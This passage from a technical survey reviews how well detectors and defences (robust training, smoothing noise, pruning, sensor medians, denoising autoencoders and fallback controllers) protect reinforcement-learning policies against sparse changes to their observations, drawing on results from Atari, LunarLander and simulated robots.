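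Breakout was harder because attacked games ended quickly, some after 112 steps, and AD3 needs time to estimate the probabilities. For the DQN policy, AD3 caught every attacked episode for four of the attacks, with a precision of 0.7. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, it also flagged about 43% of the clean ones. Against OSFW(U), its precision and recall were both 0.2.

These figures are probably optimistic. Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings that gave the best balance of precision and recall for each game and policy, so they took the attacks into account when choosing. A defender would have to choose the settings before knowing what the attack looked like. In Pong, the best settings also made AD3 ignore the first 400 steps of each game, about 27 seconds of play.

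The test attacks were also fixed in advance, and detectors generally do worse against an attacker who takes them into account.

AD3 can also miss harmful actions that form a normal pattern. In the earlier example of a displaced Pong ball, the paddle would move smoothly to a place 11 rows from the right one, so the sequence of actions could look like ordinary play even though the agent misses the ball. A detector that used both the observation and the action might detect the mistake, but only if it had an accurate observation.

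### Sensor faults without an attacker

Sensor faults also provide evidence, since a broken sensor can change a few inputs without anyone choosing which ones. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The policy was a DQN with eight inputs: the lander's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg was touching the ground. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested each fault on 20 more, starting the fault a third of the way through each episode.

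The main measure was the AUROC, the area under the curve of detection power against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of four observation faults. The delay is the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm, out of a possible 334.

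| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all inputs | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Inputs set to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some inputs shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All inputs delayed by up to 10 steps | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |

The time-series detector summarises a moving window of recent readings with statistics such as their average, range and trend. It detected zeroed and shuffled inputs almost perfectly, but these results don't show that it can find a fault in one sensor. In the zeroing test, each input had its own chance of being set to zero at every step. On average, up to 6.4 of the eight inputs could be zeroed, depending on a severity setting that is given in a configuration file and not in the paper. The leg sensors already read zero while the lander is in the air, so zeroing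 them then changes nothing.

The random timing probably also made the fault easier to find. An input that keeps switching between its true value and zero produces obvious jumps throughout the window, while a sensor that fails once and stays at zero produces only one.

The delayed observations were much harder to detect, even though the fault affected all eight inputs. Each one was a real observation from a few steps earlier, so its readings were plausible and consistent with each other. When set to catch 95% of the faulty steps, even the best detector also flagged 85% of the clean ones. For these detectors, the number of altered inputs mattered less than whether the altered readings formed a believable sequence.

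The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.705 over the nine faults and wasn't the best detector for any of them. Dilution is unlikely to be the main reason, since there were only eight inputs. PEDM had the highest average, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm because its threshold was set at the highest score on a set of clean data. A detector can therefore rank faulty steps well above clean ones and still respond too late to prevent a crash.

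Mittag and colleagues added the observation faults to recordings, so the policy never acted on the faulty readings. In a real attack, a wrong action may take the agent into unusual states, which would give the detector more evidence. That happened in a separate test where the lander's engine control sometimes got stuck. A detector that looked only for unusual observations had an AUROC of 0.919 but took an average of 45 steps to raise an alarm.

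### Averaging the scores of separate sensors

A detector that examines each input separately may suit sparse changes, depending largely on how it combines the results. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes each input's average reading over the last ten steps and how similar its latest reading is to the earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores each input. It splits the clean data repeatedly at random points and gives a high score to a case that it can separate from the rest in only a few splits. DEEDEE's final score is the average over all inputs.

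Averaging scores across inputs can hide a fault in one sensor, and a larger fault may be no easier to detect if scores are capped. Suppose scores cannot exceed 1, and clean scores average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and are independent between inputs. An input with the maximum score is then 11 standard deviations above its own average. With four inputs, it raises the overall average by 5.5 of that average's standard deviations, which is easy to detect, but with the 34 inputs of the walking robots described earlier, the rise is only 1.9. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch this fault about a third of the time.

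The energy statistic doesn't have this ceiling, because a large enough change to one input will always push it over the threshold. A defender could remove the problem by using the highest score as well as the average. Aljaafari and colleagues also mention averaging as a risk in environments with many inputs.

DEEDEE did well when noise affected every input. The tests added correlated noise to the observations in Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, and Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96 in Cartpole, even for noise that reduced the agent's reward by only 1%, and between 0.77 and 0.87 in Reacher.

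OCD, a detector from statistics, did much worse on the same noise, although it is designed to detect both sparse changes in individual inputs and dense changes across many of them. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.78 in Cartpole and 0.51 to 0.52 in Reacher. Both its sparse and dense tests look for a shift in the average of normally distributed data, but the noise probably made the readings fluctuate without moving their average much.

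The DEEDEE figures may be somewhat too high, because the tests compared steps after the noise began with earlier steps from the same episode, and detector scores can change over an episode even without a fault. Mittag and colleagues showed this by labelling the later steps of clean LunarLander episodes as faulty. Five of their eight detectors had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, and another reached 0.81. In their main results, they avoided this problem by comparing each faulty step with a clean one from the same point in an episode.

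### Testing a batch of observations

A defender can also test a batch of observations together, which helps when each one contains only weak evidence. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers by comparing features from the classifier's last hidden layer between a batch of new images and a reference set of clean ones. Like the policy detectors based on hidden features, this method measures the perturbation's effect inside the network.

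The usual score for this task is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Broda-Milian applied to building-energy data. It can need a lot of data. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, its statistical power was 91% with 100 altered images in a batch, but fell to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They argue that it mainly detects a shift in the average features, while an attack may instead change how spread out the features are.

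USAD measures that spread directly. It also adds a little random noise to each image and measures how the features respond, because altered images often lie close to the boundary between two labels and react more strongly. With batches of only ten images, USAD had a power of almost 100% at an attack budget of 4/255. The tests covered both L2 and L-infinity attacks, and included batches with as few as 20% of the images altered.

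This method would be harder to apply to a policy. To set the threshold, USAD repeatedly shuffles the new and reference images together and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the original ones. This controls the false-alarm rate if the clean images in both groups are independent samples from the same source. But ten consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so they will differ from a random sample of the whole game even without an attack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the data can also trigger an alarm.

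A batch test would also have trouble with attacks that are sparse in time. If an attacker alters six frames spread across a 535-frame game, a batch of ten will usually contain at most one of them. That is 10% of the batch, and the lowest proportion tested was 20%. Collecting ten observations also delays the alarm, by two-thirds of a second for an Atari agent.

### The limit set by whole trajectories

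Any detector can only find an attack that changes the probability of what it observes. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) therefore measure detectability in *Illusory Attacks* by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions (trajectories) with and without an attack. They argue that existing attacks are detectable because those attacks limit the size of each perturbation but not the difference between these probabilities.

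Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked trajectories, α the false-alarm rate and P the detection power. Every detector must satisfy

> α log(α / P) + (1 − α) log((1 − α) / (1 − P)) ≤ D

If D is zero, the power can't exceed the false-alarm rate, so the detector is no better than guessing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the power is at most 3% when D is 0.01, 13% when D is 0.1 and 65% when D is 1.

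D does not depend directly on the number of altered inputs. In the simple model with independent, normally distributed residuals, D for a fixed attack equals half the sum of the squared shifts. Shifting one residual by 10 gives a D of 50, and so does spreading a change with the same L2 norm evenly over all 28,224 inputs. A detector designed for the exact change would find either one equally easily. The energy and maximum statistics give different results for the two changes because they are not designed for a known set of altered inputs.

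The same reasoning applies over time. In the earlier example, the attack changed six of 535 frames and raised each attacked frame's score by two standard deviations, and neither alarm had a power above 11%. A defender who knew which six frames were attacked could add up their scores and reach a power of over 99%, but a real detector has to search for those frames among hundreds of clean ones.

Looking at whole trajectories can also reveal an attack in which every observation is normal. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a one-step task that starts in one state a third of the time and in another two-thirds of the time. If an attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, each observation is one the agent has seen before, but the first state now appears twice as often as it should. D is 0.23 for one episode, which limits the power to 24% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Over ten independent episodes,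 D is 2.3 and the limit rises to 91%. A detector that examined each observation separately would not benefit from the extra episodes, because it would not measure how often each state occurs.

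## What protects a policy against sparse changes?

Detectors miss some attacks, and an alarm doesn't undo a bad action, so operators also need ways to keep a policy working when its observation is wrong. The most dependable protection against a few large changes is redundancy. If three sensors measure the same quantity, an attacker who controls one can hardly move the median reading, however large the change. Robust training usually protects against small changes to every input, and a policy trained this way may still fail when a single input changes a lot.

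### Robust training within a box

Robust training adds a penalty for reacting to small changes in the observation. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use a common form of it:

> training loss = ordinary loss + κ × the average, over observations o, of the largest divergence between π(o) and π(o + δ) for any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The allowed perturbations form a box around the true observation. In Pedley and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, each input can move by 0.05 to 0.15 in normalised units, depending on the task.

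Even a perfect guarantee for such a box doesn't show how the policy reacts to a large change in one input. Suppose a policy with 17 inputs prefers braking to coasting by 0.1 and is linear near the current observation. If no perturbation in a box of 0.05 changes the action, the absolute sensitivities of the 17 inputs add up to at most 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. If the total is 2 and is spread evenly, each input has a sensitivity of 0.118, and an attacker who changes only one input has to move it by 0.85 to change the action. If one input accounts for the whole total, moving that input by 0.05 is enough. The guarantee is the same in both cases, although the first policy withstands a single change 17 times as large. A real network may not stay linear outside the box, so the 0.85 is not certain.

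Some networks have a built-in limit that also holds outside the box. Nie and colleagues designed one in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. The action therefore stays the same as long as no input moves by more than half the gap between the two highest scores, which is again 0.05 for a gap of 0.1. If an attacker moves one input by 1, each score can move by up to 1 and the gap by up to 2, which is 20 times the change needed to switch the action.

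### Robustness to one norm under attack in another

Tramèr and Boneh, who proved that some tasks force a choice between L1 and L-infinity robustness, also measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 images. They trained one classifier against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 and another against L1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8. The L-infinity-trained classifier was right on 71.0% of images under the L-infinity attack, but on only 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever attack worked. The L1-trained classifier scored 53.1% on this combined test and 53.4% under the L-infinity attack alone. At these budgets, robustness carried over much better from L1 to L-infinity than from L-infinity to L1.

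Training against both attacks raised the combined result to 61.1%. The attacker could reduce this to 58.0% by splitting the budget between small changes to every pixel and larger changes to a few. The computation needed for such training grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

A model trained against L-infinity attacks can also appear to resist sparse ones when it doesn't. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits on mostly black backgrounds, Tramèr and Boneh found that L-infinity training produced a first layer that ignores any pixel below a threshold, so small changes to black pixels have no effect. One large change can still cross the threshold, but gradient-based attacks won't find it because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Attacks that don't use gradients did find such changes. Even a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together classified only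 52% of images correctly under those attacks.

These results are for image classifiers, but many Atari games also have mostly black screens, so a robustly trained game policy might learn the same trick. Anyone testing such a policy against sparse changes should therefore include a search that doesn't rely on gradients.

### Smoother policies

A second approach limits how much the policy's output can change relative to any change in its input. A network has an L2 Lipschitz bound of γ if changing its input by δ never changes its output by more than γ‖δ‖₂. Unlike the box, this bound directly covers a single large change, since a change of s to one input has an L2 norm of s.

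Barbara and colleagues trained Pong policies with several network designs that enforce such a bound. The table gives the average score without an attack and the smallest attack that made the policy lose. The attack sizes appear to be in brightness levels from 0 to 255.

| Network | Bound γ | Score, no attack | Smallest winning L2 attack | Smallest winning L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
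| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 | 2.01 |

The Sandwich network with a bound of 10 withstood L2 attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary network did, and lost only 0.6 points of its normal score. Spectral normalisation, an older method, divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. At the same bound, it restricted the policy so much that the policy never learned to win.

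The improvement in L2 is encouraging for sparse changes, but these tests don't show whether the policies can withstand them. If the sizes are brightness levels, turning one black pixel white is a change of 255, well beyond the 200 that the best policy is known to withstand. The L2 attacks concentrated on meaningful parts of the screen, mainly the opponent's paddle, the puck and the white walls, but they weren't limited to a few pixels.

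Pedley and colleagues reduce sensitivity by pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero. This makes the network sparse, which is unrelated to whether a perturbation is sparse. They prove that pruning never raises one upper limit on how much return an attacker can remove. The limit includes a product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, and setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of those sizes.

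The title *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* is broader than the paper's proof, which covers only the limit on the policy's sensitivity, not the actual sensitivity. Suppose a network copies a positive input x into two hidden units and outputs the first minus 0.9 times the second. The output is 0.1x. Pruning the weight of −0.9 changes the output to x, which makes the network ten times as sensitive to x, although the size product falls from 1.90 to 1.41.

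In practice, moderate pruning helped on three simulated robots, raising performance under attack to between 1.1 and 1.6 times that of an unpruned, robustly trained policy. The best results came from removing 30–50% of the weights for two robots and 50–70% for the third. All the attacks had L-infinity limits, which cap how much each input can change but not how many inputs can change, so it remains unclear whether pruning spreads a policy's reliance over many inputs or concentrates it on a few.

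### Guarantees from added noise

If a policy already acts on noisy observations, a small perturbation is hard to distinguish from the noise and can change the outcome only so much. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a guarantee for the total reward. Their agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input at every step, during training as well as in use. The operator then plays many episodes without an attacker and measures p, the probability of success, such as winning a round. Under any attack,

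> probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the L2 norm of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. With p = 95% and B = σ, success remains at least 74% likely. With B = 2σ, the guarantee falls to 36%.

For games with a range of scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the chance of reaching each score. Suppose an agent can score 0, 10 or 20, and it scores at least 10 in 95% of games and 20 in 80%. Its average is 17.5. With B = σ, the two probabilities stay at or above 74% and 44%, so the average is at least 11.8.

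The attacker may divide B freely among inputs and time steps, and may react to what has happened so far. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that change only a few inputs or act at only a few time steps. In the proof, the worst case is an attack that uses all of B on one input at the first step. But the noise is the same in every direction, so a dense perturbation of equal L2 norm could serve as the worst case just as well, and the proof doesn't show that sparse attacks are the most harmful in practice.

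However, covering a few large changes takes a large L2 budget. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) on a single frame uses a budget of 1, and doing so on six frames uses √6 ≈ 2.4. Changing all 7,056 pixels by 0.001 on each of 100 frames uses only 0.84. An operator therefore needs about three times as much noise to cover the six-frame attack as to cover the dense one.

In Pong and Cartpole experiments, the guaranteed reward of smoothed policies was higher than the reward undefended policies earned under attack. But the Pong result is for a single rally of about 100 steps, and Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees don't scale to full games. One likely reason is that an attacker with a fixed budget per rally has √21 ≈ 4.6 times that budget over 21 rallies.

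Two related methods also use Gaussian noise. *CROP* (2021) bounds either the average or a chosen percentile of the total reward, and can also smooth each state separately to get a lower bound that always holds. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the bound on the average directly by optimisation, and covers budgets in L2 and other norms.

### Laplace and uniform noise for L1 budgets

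Other kinds of noise give guarantees in the L1 norm. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than normal noise. If its scale is b, an attack with a total L1 norm of B can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(B/b), and therefore

> probability of success ≥ 1 − (1 − p)e^(B/b)

With uniform noise between −λ and λ, at most a share B/(2λ) of the attacked range falls outside the clean range, so the probability of success is at least p − B/(2λ). Both arguments come from work on classifiers. They extend to a whole episode if B is the sum over all its steps, because the factors e^(B/b) multiply across steps and the non-overlapping shares add.

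L1 noise makes little difference against one large change, although it seems the natural choice against sparse changes. The table shows how much noise an agent needs for a guaranteed success rate of 50% when a single pixel changes by its full range once in an episode. Noise is given as its standard deviation divided by that range.

| Noise | p = 80% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.19 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
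| Laplace | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The rows are so similar because a change to one input has the same size in L1 and L2. Uniform noise works best for an agent that often fails under noise, and Laplace noise works best for one that almost never does.

The main obstacle is that the noise worsens normal performance. With the smallest noise in the table, about 70 of 7,056 black pixels would appear at least as bright as white at every step. An agent would have to find a ball of a few pixels among them and still succeed 99% of the time. More noise raises the guarantee only if p doesn't fall too far, and p is likely to fall quickly in tasks that depend on small objects.

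### Removing inputs at random

An agent can guard against a limited number of changed inputs, however large the changes, by acting on a random selection of inputs and blanking out the rest. An altered input that the agent doesn't use has no effect. Suppose an agent sees 100 randomly chosen pixels of each 7,056-pixel frame and wins 95% of its games. If an attacker alters one pixel in each of six frames, the chance that the agent sees any altered pixel is at most 6 × 100 / 7,056 = 8.5%. The agent therefore wins at least 86.5% of the time, provided the attacker can't predict the selection.

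The same removal also hides the ball. A four-pixel object would be completely invisible in 94% of frames. A Pong policy has to depend on a few pixels to follow the ball, and the method limits that dependence.

Random removal suits an agent with many overlapping sensors better. Consider a robot with 20 sensors that runs its policy on every possible set of five sensors and takes the action with the most votes. One corrupted sensor is in a quarter of the sets, so it can change at most a quarter of the votes. If an action receives more than 75% of the votes, it would also have won without the corruption. The robot can check this at every step, even if the sensor stays corrupted for the whole episode. This takes 15,504 runs of the policy per step, or a random sample of them, and the policy has to choose good actions from only five readings.

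This argument, like those for Laplace and uniform noise, comes from work on classification. The three methods for policies described above add Gaussian noise to the inputs instead of removing some of them.

### The median of three sensors

Suppose a drone is at a height of 2.00 metres, and its three height sensors report 1.98, 2.01 and 2.03. An attacker changes the third reading to 9.00. The average rises from 2.01 to 4.33 metres, but the median stays at 2.01. If the attacker changes the reading to −5 instead, the median falls to 1.98. As long as the attacker changes only one reading, the median stays within the range of the other two.

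This protection depends only on the number of corrupted sensors, not the size of the change, so it suits sparse attacks better than any norm-based guarantee. It also limits the error from a change to one input, however large, to a few centimetres, which robust training can handle. A policy that is safe within a box of 0.05 metres could safely act on the median here, but not on the third sensor alone.

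An attacker who controls two of the three sensors can set both to 9.00, which makes the median 9.00 too. In general, the median of 2q + 1 sensors withstands q corrupted ones. The sensors also have to fail independently. One false signal corrupts the readings of all three GPS receivers, and one compromised data link can alter three correct readings at once. Without an attack, the median is slightly noisier than the average. For three equally accurate sensors with normally distributed errors, its standard deviation is 0.67 of a single sensor's, compared with 0.58 for the average.

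### Sensors that measure different things

Few machines have three copies of every sensor, but the readings of different sensors are often related by the laws of motion. Speed readings, for example, can be used to predict how position readings should change. Secure state estimation uses these relations to estimate the true state when some sensors give false readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) studied it for linear systems with known dynamics, assuming the attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of sensors. The defender collects readings over several steps and looks for the state that fits them with the fewest sensors assumed to be corrupted.

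The defender can always recover the state despite q corrupted sensors only if the remaining sensors would still determine the state after any 2q were removed. Otherwise, for some set of 2q sensors, two different states can fit the same readings, one if the first half of the set is corrupted and the other if the second half is. The corrupted sensors must therefore be a minority, so at most one of three or four, or two of five.

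Correcting a corrupted reading can require more than a simple majority of uncorrupted sensors. Suppose a cart has two position sensors and a speed sensor. Over three seconds, the first position sensor reports 0, 1 and 2 metres, the second reports 5, 6 and 7 metres, and the speed sensor reports 1 metre per second. The speed is consistent with both sets of positions, so the defender knows that one position sensor is wrong but not which. A third position sensor in place of the speed sensor would show which one is wrong. Detecting an attack therefore takes less redundancy than correcting the reading.

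An attacker who alters the second sensor only after the cart has started moving is easier to detect, because the measured position jumps by 5 metres while the speed sensor still reads 1 metre per second. The evidence in the earlier lander example was also a jump.

Checking every possible set of corrupted sensors quickly becomes slow as the number of sensors grows. Defenders can replace the count of corrupted sensors with a sum similar to the L1 norm, the same relaxation that attackers use in place of L0. A bigger problem for learned policies is that the method needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and engineers often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. The method also doesn't help when all the inputs are pixels from one camera that the attacker controls.

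### Detecting and repairing an observation

An agent without a second sensor can try to reconstruct a reading from its recent history. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) put two autoencoders in front of a trained policy, which they leave unchanged. Both autoencoders have a memory of earlier observations.

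The detector learns from clean recordings to reproduce normal sequences. It raises an alarm when the largest difference between any input and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold, so it is a maximum detector. The second network, the denoiser, learns to recover the true observations from altered ones and takes over only after an alarm. To train it, Xiong and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to recorded observations, so they did not need to attack a running robot.

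They tested the defence on five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, and one trained by PPO. Four kinds of attack altered the observations, with L-infinity budgets of 0.075 to 0.15 per input. The table gives the reward without an attack and the lowest reward under any of the four attacks.

| Robot (inputs) | TD3: no attack, defended | TD3: attacked, undefended | TD3: attacked, defended | PPO: no attack, defended | PPO: attacked, undefended | PPO: attacked, defended |
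|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,506 | 267 | 2,219 | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d (17) | 4,712 | 187 | 4,005 | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 |
| Ant (111) | 5,804 | −893 | 2,137 | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid (376) | 5,438 | 420 | 4,042 | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 |

The defence helped in every case, though far more for some policies than for others. Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their original reward. Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, which trains the policy itself against a learned attacker. Their defence had the higher average reward under attack for six of the ten policies, and the higher worst-case reward for five.

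An attacker who knew about the detector and denoiser could reduce the defended reward by up to a further 28%. In other cases, this knowledge made the attack weaker, and the reward rose by as much as 63%. A capable attacker would never do worse with more knowledge, since they could ignore it. These attacks were therefore evidently far from the strongest possible, and the 28% isn't a reliable worst case.

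All these attacks changed each input by at most a small amount. A large change to one input should set off the detector easily, because the detector measures the largest difference. It is less certain that the denoiser can repair such a change, because its training included none like it. Training it on the same recordings with large changes to a few inputs seems a simple remedy, but someone would have to test whether this works.

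A repair based on history also accumulates error over time, while a median of working sensors does not. If a robot loses its position sensor and estimates its position from a speed that is wrong by 0.2 metres per second, the estimate will be 1 metre off after five seconds and 12 metres off after a minute.

### Acting on an alarm

An agent that can't repair its observation can switch to another controller. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) trains one policy for normal conditions and another for attacks, with a supervisor that chooses between them. The supervisor compares the agent's reward with the expected reward, without examining the observation, and learns to switch when the reward stays below what was expected.

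Such a supervisor works the same way however many inputs are altered, but it can react only after the agent has lost some reward. Havens and colleagues acknowledge this delay and say that the supervisor may have to be exposed to long attacks before it learns to recognise them. The method also assumes that the agent still receives true rewards while running and that the attacker can't alter them.

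A simpler fallback is a controller that doesn't use the suspect inputs, such as the walking controller without sensors described earlier. Attackers can't mislead it through those inputs, but it may perform worse than the policy under attack. In the traffic experiment with false vehicles, drivers waited longer under fixed signal timings than under the attacked policy, so switching to fixed timings after a correct alarm would have lengthened their waits. Switching would make sense only if the operator feared a much stronger attack.

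Stopping is safe for a robot arm that can hold its position, but not for a car in a bend or a robot in mid-stride. Stopping also lets an attacker disable the agent with one obviously false reading.

An agent can respond to alarms more often if false alarms do little harm. Xiong and colleagues' least accurate detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean observations. The policies lost at most 9% of their reward because each flagged observation was replaced with a reconstruction that was usually close to the true one. If the robot had instead shut down at each alarm, it would have run for only 20 steps on average, assuming independent alarms.

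When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. Suppose an attacker alters one observation in a thousand, and the detector catches 90% of altered observations but also flags 1% of unaltered ones. Only about 8% of its alarms are then correct. If responding to a real attack saves 50 units of reward, responding to every alarm saves an average of about 4 units per alarm, before subtracting losses from false alarms. A repair that loses 1 unit when the alarm is false is therefore worthwhile, but an emergency stop that loses 20 is not. An operator could set a low alarm threshold for repairs and a much higher one for stopping, or require a second, independent sign of an attack before the agent stops.
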